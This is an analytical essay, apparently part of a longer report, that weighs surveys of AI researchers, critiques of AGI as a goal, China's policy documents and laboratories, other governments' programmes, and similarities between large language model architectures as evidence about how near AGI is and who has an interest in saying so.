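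Four later surveys reached broader groups. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that asked mainly about hopes and fears. AAAI polled its own community for its 2025 report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest results, drawn from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers.

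| When | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals | About 15% | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Even chance by 2047 |
| June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, 77% of them in universities or research organisations | 7.6% | Do you agree that AGI "is inevitable"? | 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, 25% neither |
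| Published March 2025 | Some of 475 respondents, 67% of them academics | Not stated in the introduction | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| April to May 2026 | A standing expert panel | Not comparable | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; median year 2050 |

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, small changes in wording moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites another inconsistent pair of answers. The researchers saw a 25% chance of such a machine by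 the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. They evidently had no settled view of AGI for a survey to record.

Grace's respondents also changed their minds quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares their 2047 date with the 2060 date from a similar survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT appeared. Most of these researchers didn't acquire a stake in OpenAI that year, so the shift probably had more to do with the chatbot's abilities than with money.

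The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

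Their own survey has problems as well. They invited 99,516 people, and the 7.6% response rate counts the 7,595 who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis used answers from 4,260 (4.3%). The survey also didn't define AGI, and it asked whether AGI is "inevitable". Someone who expects AGI in 500 years could agree that it is and still think that today's companies are exaggerating.

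The most quoted result from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. But they asked for "one thing", so the 3% leaves out anyone who worried most about misinformation and almost as much about extinction. They work in a department that studies science and society, and they recommend more public dialogue about AI, which is the kind of work such departments do. Neither that interest nor the interest in existential risk behind Grace's survey is a reason to reject the results.

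### What became of the 76%

AAAI's figure soon became a standard reply to the companies. Barfield, for example, cited it as a sign that most academics doubted larger language models would lead to AGI. The 76% may describe a small group, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% of the 475 respondents answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered on AGI fell within that range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

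AAAI's community also showed little enthusiasm for AGI as a goal. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly. The wording favored that answer, since few people would say they prefer unacceptable risks.

The results of 2026 have made doubts about scaling much less convincing. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve any of them by 2040 at 30% or less.

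Whether this refutes the 76% depends on what counts as scaling "current" approaches. In 2024 many people would have taken the phrase to mean larger models and more text. Companies have since also rewarded models for reaching correct answers through long reasoning, given them tools and let many copies work together. But these methods weren't wholly new when AAAI's report came out, and its chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's early paper on reward-based training. If the phrase covers these methods, the majority badly underestimated where existing approaches could lead, but if it covers only larger models and more text, nobody has tested their prediction, because no leading company relied on size alone.

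Another of AAAI's findings has fared similarly. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. Claude, a neural network, did much of the work to find the proof. Symbolic methods also contributed, because Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, but they accounted for much less than half of the reasoning.

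None of this settles whether AGI has arrived, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected it to take decades. Under the panel's demanding definition, a commercial system would have to beat all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post gives a stricter definition that requires AI to beat the top human performance.

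The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not to roughly the late 2050s. The panelists were also predicting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. They answered before Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, those who had also answered in summer 2025 expected AI to have a slightly larger effect on society by 2040 than they had before.

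In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, but it suggests that the profession does not dismiss powerful AI as marketing.

The 76% figure is therefore poor evidence today about how far off AGI is, though it is still decent evidence that doubt was common among academics in early 2025. The doubters seem to have been too pessimistic, but that alone is no reason to think they were insincere.

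### Is AGI a useful scientific idea?

Academics also disagree about whether the term helps research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that it doesn't. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and think that talk of AGI worsens all of them. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is the "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of incentives or luck rather than scientific merit.

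They would instead have researchers pursue many specific goals, such as a more accurate test for a disease, which would make failure easier to see. Arseny Moskvichev, who works at the chipmaker AMD and the Santa Fe Institute, similarly complained to Science News that with the goal so poorly defined, "there's also no roadmap for reaching it". But if the field needs a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI. The success of general models since 2025 is also awkward for them. Models that can write software, prove theorems and read contracts came from a fairly single-minded pursuit of generality, and separate projects might not have done as well.

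Margaret Mitchell's and Andrew Smart's affiliations don't suggest a single motive. Mitchell works at Hugging Face, which hosts a huge number of specialised models and might gain if the field valued such models more. Smart works at Google, which is trying to build AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to make AGI measurable. Their breakdown by ability is probably the most useful part of their work, because it shows researchers what a model can't do. The total score is more arbitrary, since it depends on how much weight each ability gets. If memory storage counted for 25% of the score instead of 10%, and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, GPT-5, which scored zero on memory storage, would fall from 57% to about 48%.

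Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he has advised Musk's company xAI. A score that climbs towards 100% makes AGI look close, which could help both organisations. But anyone can check the tests and dispute the weights, which makes the definition less useful for hype than a vague one.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that AGI had already arrived so that people would stop treating it as a finishing line. They thought people resisted the idea for reasons that included commitment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and fear of the economic consequences. This argument about critics' motives has the same weakness as arguments about companies' motives, because the evidence may have persuaded a researcher to favour a rival theory.

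Norvig also has closer ties to industry than his Stanford post suggests, since AAAI's report lists him under Google. But the 2023 essay seems unlikely to be a sales pitch, because it gave the same status to chatbots from Google's competitors.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) rely much less on the term AGI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended tasks. If they are right, knowing when a model passes some threshold for AGI would be little help in predicting when hospitals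 or courts will change.

Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor are best known for *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book about what AI can't do. Their statement that AI is transformative may displease readers who came to them for scepticism, so it is some evidence that they believe it. The evidence is weak because a moderate position between two noisy camps also attracts readers.

### Do money and employment change researchers' views?

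In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to AI that could do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample was small, with seven current laboratory employees and nine academics. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations.

The interviewees gave several explanations. Sceptics pointed out that laboratories depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. One interviewee who had worked at a laboratory said people there had watched earlier objections "turn out to be false". Others said that "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made the same point to Barfield.

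The four former laboratory employees in the study had mixed views. Four people are too few to conclude much from, and they may still own shares or may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues.

The larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether companies teach their staff to promote AI. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but 7% of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of those elsewhere. Perhaps they see more hype, or have to build what their sales departments promised. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share of researchers in academia and industry worried most about existential risk. Most of these firms weren't trying to build AGI, so the survey provides little evidence about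 OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

Employees of the leading companies sometimes ask for restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Signing can't have carried much career risk when people that senior also signed, and the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down alone. It also repeats the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. So the signatories fit the usual picture of company loyalists in how powerful they expect AI to become, but not in what they want governments to do.

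*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared the technology industry's support for academics with the tobacco industry's, and found that many computer science professors at four leading universities had taken money from big technology companies. It didn't measure whether the money changed the professors' views on AGI.

None of these studies distinguishes between money changing researchers' minds and companies choosing researchers who already agree. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 academics, 300 expect AGI soon. If companies hire 100 people from the group, including 70 believers, then 70% of the hires are believers, compared with 26% (230 of 900) of those who stayed in academia. If companies instead hire 100 people at random, including 30 believers, and 40 of the others change their minds after a year on a large salary, the figures are 70% and 30%. A survey taken at one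 moment could hardly distinguish the two cases.

Researchers could start by surveying PhD students about AGI before and after they take jobs, since many leave for industry at about the same time. Students who turned down an industry offer would make a useful comparison, because the company wanted them too. A funder could award grants at random among applications of similar quality, then survey both winners and losers. If the winners became more confident about AGI and the losers didn't, the grant would be the likely cause, though it could have worked by paying for experiments that gave the winners better evidence.

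## State-backed laboratories: policy documents, budgets and publications

State-backed laboratories depend on officials for money, buildings and status, so their directors may describe their work in whatever terms officials favour, much as professors word grant applications to suit the funder. The fullest public evidence about such laboratories comes from China. Outsiders mostly read it in English, and the English versions can contain stronger claims than the Chinese originals.

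### One term, two translations

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Translators therefore have to choose between "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI", which are quite different things.

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets government policy up to 2030. One sentence in the plan encourages several new kinds of AI and includes the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Two contributors to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) interpreted the clause differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society took it to mean that China would "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, translated it as the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". A full translation on the website of WKO, Austria's chamber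 of commerce, uses "general AI", which could mean either.

If Triolo is right, the Chinese government has taken an official interest in machines that match people at most mental work, whereas Costigan's view implies that it wants AI with more uses, of the kind nearly every AI company already sells.

Ordinary Chinese usage supports Costigan. CSET's translators explain in a note to Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI by the term, without implying that it thinks like a person. Hannas, Chang and colleagues came to a similar view in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) after looking at hundreds of Chinese documents. They point to the word order, in which "general" describes "artificial intelligence" as a whole. A Chinese writer could put "general" directly before "intelligence", as in English, but few do.

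The plan's next sentence supports Triolo's reading. In it, the drafters promote general-purpose large models, using the same word for "general". Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, infers that they regard these models and 通用人工智能 as separate things. This is a good argument, because companies already sell general-purpose large models, while the plan treats 通用人工智能 as something to explore paths towards. But the drafters may have meant AI much broader than today's models, whether or not it resembled a human mind.

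Another line in the plan may come closer to AGI than this clause, which Costigan thinks is the closest. The plan's list of frontier research includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which sounds more like AGI in the English sense. But the promise appears under brain science, after the treatment of brain diseases, with no date or budget. The AI entry in the same list covers chips, software, algorithms and data.

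CSET's own researchers haven't kept to one translation. In 2022 they rejected "AGI" as too ambiguous. A year later CSET published their finding that China's claims to be working towards "artificial general intelligence" were genuine. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the term again, but it returned that May in the subtitle of *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025). An American official who read only the 2023 summary would have seen the claim in its strongest form without learning that the researchers had doubts about the term.

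### The Beijing institute and its director

Song-Chun Zhu (Zhu Songchun in Chinese order) clearly means more by "general" AI than "general-purpose" AI. He says a general AI must be able to take on unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values. His proposed test for it, the Tong Test, borrows from tests of infant development.

Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in late 2020 with support from Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Education also backed it, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The institute works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities and has room for 1,000 staff. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*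 calls it the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. The institute had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities, and in October 2022 the state made it host to the country's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence.

From the start, Zhu chose not to build very large language models, which train on trillions of words for the single, simple task of predicting the next word. He wants "small data, big task" instead, in which a system learns to do many things from few examples, as a child does. He considers large models a mistake in method and too expensive. He has compared China's achievements with large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

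In March 2023 Zhu proposed to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body he belongs to, that China treat AGI as today's "two bombs, one satellite". The phrase refers to the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite, and it is about the most prestigious comparison a Chinese scientist can make. If the government had agreed, Zhu's institute would have been an obvious candidate for funding. But a scientist who believed AGI would matter as much as nuclear weapons would have made the same proposal, so it is weak evidence of Zhu's motive.

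On 11 January 2025 Zhu spoke at a Peking University forum, and Yuan interviewed him for a state-run news agency. Zhu said the contest over general AI was also a struggle for "control of the narrative". He argued that Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country can overcome. In his account, people elsewhere then lose confidence and invest cautiously, while international capital flows to the United States and funds the next round of research, which helps make the barriers real.

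Sociologists of expectations describe much the same mechanism. Zhu wanted China to tell its own grand story about AI, rather than reject such stories altogether. His would be built on technological self-reliance and "cultural renaissance", themes that suit the Communist Party. A story in which good algorithms matter more than chips would also suit an institute that works on algorithms. Nine days later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as leading American models with relatively little computing power. That helped Zhu's case that China could compete, but R1 was a large language model, the kind of system he had dismissed as a dead end.

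Zhu's research is better evidence of what he believes. He worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years, and according to CSET this work shaped his views on why and how to build AGI. Hannas and colleagues picked out 24 Chinese papers that address the weaknesses of large language models, and Zhu co-wrote six of them. One of the six discusses what such models lack as a route to AGI. It dates from 2023, when Chinese companies were rushing to copy ChatGPT in the "Battle of the Hundred Models". A director who only wanted money and attention would probably have joined them.

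His refusal to do so is therefore fairly good evidence that he means what he says, although he gave up less than a company would have, because the state had already given him a building and a mission. His approach also needs fewer of the chips that American export controls have made scarce. Hannas and colleagues point out that an AI with built-in values should appeal to a government that worries about what chatbots might tell people.

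Zhu was sincere when he said that large language models lacked mathematical reasoning, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is strong evidence against this claim.

In a later interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, reported in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using it "as a term for fundraising". He then described Tongtong, his institute's simulated child, as the first AGI agent. Tongtong began in a small room with some toys and now lives in a virtual town, where she does household tasks and interacts with different kinds of people. Few researchers elsewhere would call that AGI. Zhu's suspicion of entrepreneurs also applies to his own institute, which exists to build AGI and would gain a lot from having built the first one.

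### Inferring intent from papers and grants

In 2023, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues at CSET checked whether Chinese scientists were doing the research that their leaders talked about. They listed a dozen areas in which AI fell short of people or might learn from the brain, including memory, common sense and learning from a few examples. They searched for Chinese- and English-language papers on these areas, mainly from 2018 to 2022, and had a specialist judge which were relevant.

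To find more papers, they scored the ones they had. A paper got two points if the specialist thought it significant, and one point each for a good journal, many citations, many downloads, and funding from a national ministry or one of the two national research funds. They then searched for other work by anyone who had written a paper that scored three or more. After searching further and removing some papers, they had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors.

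They conclude that the effort is genuine because the government named general AI as an aim in 2017, leading scientists say they are pursuing it, the state funds related research, and the research exists.

| Institution | Papers among the 850 |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
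| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | 39 |

CSET adds these five figures to get 587 and says that the five institutions account for 70% of the papers. That percentage is almost certainly too high, because the sum counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of the institutions. The study covers 370 Chinese institutions with an average of 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440, far more than the 850 papers. Overlap between these five is especially likely, since Zhu's institute shares researchers with Peking University.

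A bigger problem is that a government that only wanted better robots, medical software and surveillance would also pay for work on memory, perception and planning. Only 61 of the 850 papers discuss AGI in general rather than one of these topics. The researchers also left out thousands of papers on routine uses of AI, so the 850 can't show what share of China's effort goes towards general AI. They didn't run the same search on another country either. France or Canada might well produce a similar mix of topics, and that wouldn't prove that either had a national AGI programme.

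A more persuasive check uses a list of 20 Chinese organisations that the researchers had named in 2022 as saying they were pursuing general AI. Seventeen of these appeared among the author affiliations in the study, with an average of 25.2 papers each. Big institutes publish more on everything, which explains some of the difference, but organisations that talk about general AI do seem to work on it too. The study is decent evidence about the scientists but much weaker evidence about the government, which funds many things.

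The 2025 report by Hannas and colleagues goes further and calls general AI China's "state-sponsored goal", citing their own 2022 report. Most of the new official texts they quote come from below the national government, from Beijing's city government and one of its districts. They also quote a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their review of 63 papers on large language models and general AI, including Zhu's, shows that many Chinese scientists doubted that large models were enough, but it is not evidence of what the state wants.

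Hannas used to be the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China. In both reports, he and his colleagues recommend that the United States do more to monitor foreign science through published material, which is their speciality. They may recommend it because they have seen how useful it is, but the case for funding work like theirs also gets stronger as readers take Chinese AGI research more seriously.

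### Has China made AGI a national goal?

Johnson makes the strongest claim, calling AGI a top-priority project of the Party's planners. He traces it from the 2017 plan through Xi Jinping's speeches to the AI+ policy of August 2025, under which the government wants to use AI across the whole economy. In his view, spreading practical AI and seeking AGI are parts of one strategy, so evidence that the government is spreading practical AI doesn't count against the claim that it is also seeking AGI.

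Much of Johnson's evidence depends on translation. In 2017 the drafters mentioned "data-driven" general AI "mathematical models and theory", which the newsletter High Capacity describes as a single passing reference. Johnson concedes that Xi didn't use the term in a 2018 speech but thinks the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". A 2025 industry ministry meeting he cites was about general-purpose large models, and none of his quotations from the AI+ policy contains the term. If he takes officials to want AGI whether or not they use the word, it's hard to see what document could count as evidence against his view.

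His local examples are stronger because they are commitments by governments with money to spend. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, including shared computing power, open datasets and "new paths" through robots and brain-like systems. In April 2025 Shanghai's government announced a programme that divided the subject into five branches.

But local subsidies also give companies a strong incentive to call their products general AI, even when they make factory software. Late in 2023, more than 300 teams entered a national competition for "general AI" applications in Anhui province, where winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there.

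Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) stated that China "has not officially designated AGI as a national goal", although it noted that the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, had discussed the idea in April 2023. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasted the long-term development goals of Chinese policy with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

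Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called the 2026 plan's clause about general AI the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is correct only if the same Chinese term meant something else in 2017, as Qian thinks it did. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) described the mention as notable but deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" does not commit anyone to a date or a method.

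The rest of the plan is mostly about using AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan, while the disputed term seems to appear once. The plan has a section of AI+ projects on science, industry, consumer goods, welfare, government and international cooperation, but none on AGI. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan reasonably infers that officials see AGI as a long-term interest that isn't urgent. Despite the plan's many mentions of AI, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found its tone on the subject "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many of the world's best models.

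Published budgets also suggest a focus on practical uses of AI rather than AGI. In January 2025 China launched an $8.4 billion AI fund, according to WMAL (2025), an American radio station summarising a Wall Street Journal report, which presented the fund as backing for a practical strategy. The headline targets concern the size of the industry. OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN* lists the 2017 goal of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. China could meet that goal by selling cameras and chatbots, without developing AGI.

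This doesn't rule out a secret programme or an unstated hope. A state can also act on AGI without naming it as a goal. The Wire China notes that the Biden administration reportedly introduced its controls on chip exports partly to stay ahead of China in AGI.

Qian offers the best account of how the term got into the plan. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced, and thinks the push came from scientists. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. Some of the plan's wording closely follows speeches by leading AI scientists over the previous two years. If Qian is right, the clause is better evidence of what scientists wanted from the state than of what the state's leaders wanted.

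The scientists also adapt their language to the officials. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories interpret the AI+ policy creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training and had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. An American laboratory might have announced a step towards AI that improves itself, but the institute wrote about "agentic" abilities and the government's targets for AI use. This wording is also strategic, but it plays down the ambition. Counting mentions of AGI would therefore miss some of the Chinese laboratories that are working towards it.

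### What the analysts may gain

Each group of analysts has some reason to prefer its own answer. The Jamestown Foundation, for example, began in 1984 by helping defectors from the Soviet bloc, and many of its readers work in national security, where an article about a hidden Chinese priority is more useful than one about better hospital software.

Trivium and Sinolytics advise companies that do business in China. Subsidies and rules matter more to these clients than a distant goal like AGI, and a China bent on supremacy would be bad for trade. Caixin is a Chinese publication subject to censorship. Concordia AI, which publishes AI Safety in China, works with Chinese institutions and wants countries to cooperate on safety. That cooperation is easier if China isn't racing.

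Qian says the view that China isn't much interested in AGI is becoming harder to defend. Her judgement deserves a little extra weight because she works in AI governance research, where people have found that view comforting. Her judgement also fits the documents better than the claim that China has a national AGI project or that it is completely indifferent to AGI.

### Chinese companies

In America, talk of AGI can raise a company's valuation and win it political support. Charles Sun of Yale notes in DigiChina's forum that China's procurement rules, cheap electricity and local subsidies all favour companies that use Chinese chips and serve official priorities. A Chinese founder gains less with officials by talking about AGI than by talking about factories, although talk of AGI may still appeal to investors and recruits.

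Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said publicly that he wants to build AGI, and in 2025 he said the company was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. He is more believable than most because his hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, so he didn't need to talk about AGI to attract investors. Talking about it may have helped him hire, though, since ambitious young researchers in Hangzhou, like those in San Francisco, want to work on ambitious goals.

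Alibaba's motives are harder to judge. In June 2021, well before ChatGPT, its research arm announced a trillion-parameter model and said it wanted to develop the world's leading general AI model. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that "AGI is a certainty" and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The early date is some evidence that Alibaba is sincere. But it also sells cloud computing, and customers will probably rent more of it if they expect superintelligence.

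Johnson cites Wu's remark as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, but a listed company's chief executive doesn't speak for the Party, even if it watches him closely. He may not speak for his whole company either. Geopolitechs says that Chinese companies often have no shared definition of AGI, so such remarks tend to be personal views.

Other companies mix the same motives. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, explained his route to AGI in an interview just before the company went public. Qian accepts that a sceptic could call this business hype, but she notes that founders, academics and state-backed scientists describe similar routes, which she thinks goes beyond coordinated messaging. Whether similar designs are a sign of coordination is a separate question. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China should leave AGI to the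 Americans and use AI to solve practical problems, and Huawei sells equipment to the industries that have those problems.

MiniMax shows how little the term AGI can reveal about a company. According to Qian, other Chinese companies think MiniMax is purely commercial and has no ambition to build AGI. Yet its chief executive has said what he thinks AGI will require, and in February 2026 the company reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories describe such progress as a step towards AGI. MiniMax may only want cheaper software, but it would do much the same work if it were trying to build AGI.

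### Government programmes elsewhere

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. It wanted Congress to give long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military.

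Zhu had made almost the same proposal to his own government 20 months earlier, using a different bomb programme as the model. Both proposals came from advisory bodies, which can recommend an enormous programme without having to fund it or answer for its failure.

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin a programme with more modest aims, the Genesis Mission, which links the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories so that AI can speed up research. The order also invokes the Manhattan Project but doesn't mention AGI. It gave the department 270 days to try to show the system working on at least one scientific problem, a goal that outsiders could check far more easily than progress towards AGI.

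According to Trivium, an article in Study Times, the journal of the Chinese Communist Party's main training school, argued that China should take "extraordinary measures" of its own and named "Project Genesis" among the unconventional methods that America uses to compete. Officials in each country can thus use the other's programme to argue for a bigger one at home, whether or not either government is trying to build AGI.

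Japan has described something like AGI without using the term. Under its Moonshot programme, which set its first goals in 2020, the government funds research towards robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people by 2050. One target is a system that makes scientific discoveries on its own. Japanese officials had little reason to call this AGI, because the programme already had an ambitious name and the country's shrinking workforce was enough to justify wanting robots.

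| Official text | Does it name AGI? | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | One passing phrase, translation disputed | Targets for the size of the AI industry |
| Beijing city's measures, 2023 | In the title, same Chinese term | Shared computing, data and research support |
| US commission's report, 2024 | Yes, with a definition | Nothing, because it only advises Congress |
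| Genesis Mission order, 2025 | No | A shared research system, with deadlines |
| China's Five-Year Plan, 2026 | One clause, translation disputed | No date or sum for general AI |
| China's work report, 2026 | No | Using AI more widely that year |
| Japan's Moonshot goal for AI and robots | No | Research towards self-taught robots by 2050 |

Advisers and local governments generally mention AGI more readily than the national governments that pay for the largest programmes. One reason may be that finance ministries prefer goals they can measure. National officials may also doubt that AGI is close, or may not want to alarm rivals and voters. The texts don't show which of these explanations are correct.

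Counting words in American documents will be even less useful if officials follow the order in the White House's September fact sheet and write "Super Intelligence" for any kind of AI, because the term could then appear in contracts for routine software, such as programs that sort mail.

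## Shared architectures: what similar model designs show about coordination

Chinese laboratories often describe their work in terms that suit their government, yet many of them build models that closely resemble American and European ones. The resemblance could come from coordination (agreement or common direction between laboratories), from copying, or from engineers separately reaching the same answer to the same problem.

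### What leading models have in common

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers calculate how much each earlier token matters to the current one, and its feed-forward layers then process the result. Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the model's output. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka finds recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

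Many newer models replace most of their feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 work this way, according to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can generate text. This design lets developers build a model with a very large number of parameters but run only a small share of them for each token.

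DeepSeek also uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record of earlier tokens and expands it when needed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that this reduces the memory needed to process long documents.

Laboratories then use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as sums or programming tasks, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

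The models also use similar shares of their parameters for each token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives the specifications of six large mixture-of-experts models that Meta, Mistral, Tencent, MiniMax, StepFun and Moonshot released in autumn 2026. The share is between 3.7% and 6.4% in all six models, and the companies are based in the United States, France and China.

Such comparisons leave out most of the companies whose statements about AGI get the most attention. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives "essential information" such as known limitations and safety performance, but not the model's full design. The evidence therefore comes mainly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the best of these.

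### How Moonshot reused DeepSeek's design

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, about half a year after DeepSeek released V3. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), acknowledges that its design is similar to V3's and compares the two models feature by feature.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts used per token | 8 of 256 | 8 of 384 |
| Shared experts, used for every token | 1 | 1 |
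| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without a choice of experts | 3 | 1 |
| Experts sorted into groups | Yes | No |

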